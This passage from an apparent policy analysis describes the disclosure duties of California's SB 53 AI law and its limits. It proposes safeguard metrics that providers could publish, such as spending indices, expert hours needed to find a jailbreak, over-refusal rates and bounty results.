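California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is binding but requires less detail about safeguards. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies the main duties to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to assess whether their measures work. With each new or substantially modified model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results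 and the involvement of outside evaluators.

The law doesn't require a standard measure of robustness or any figure for safety spending. Developers explain in their own frameworks which modifications are substantial enough to report, so a modest change to a classifier may go unreported. They may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions where they can do so safely.

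From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report won't help much with measuring robustness, because it will combine companies' incidents anonymously, and a jailbreak that causes no serious harm generally won't count as an incident. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that SB 53 has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. The law prohibits false or misleading statements, but someone has to discover them before it can be enforced.

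### What providers could safely publish

Providers could make outside research much easier without revealing their budgets. Suppose a company publishes its spending on resisting attacks as an index, with 2025 set to 100. Then

ln(spending) = ln(index) + a constant

and the provider term in a panel study absorbs the constant. The estimate of β is exactly the same as it would be with dollars, as long as the company counts the same costs every year.

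Figures on robustness need a little more care, because they could direct attackers to the weakest domain. A provider could wait until it has fixed the jailbreaks found in a test, or publish ranges such as 1–3 or 3–10 hours. With those precautions, it could publish:

- the date of each important safeguard change, with the products and domains it covers;
- an index of spending on resisting attacks, divided by domain where possible;
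- the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak in each domain, with the number of searches that failed;
- the share of harmless requests refused in the same domains;
- the number of people who entered each bounty programme, the number of valid jailbreaks they found, and the median time to a fix.
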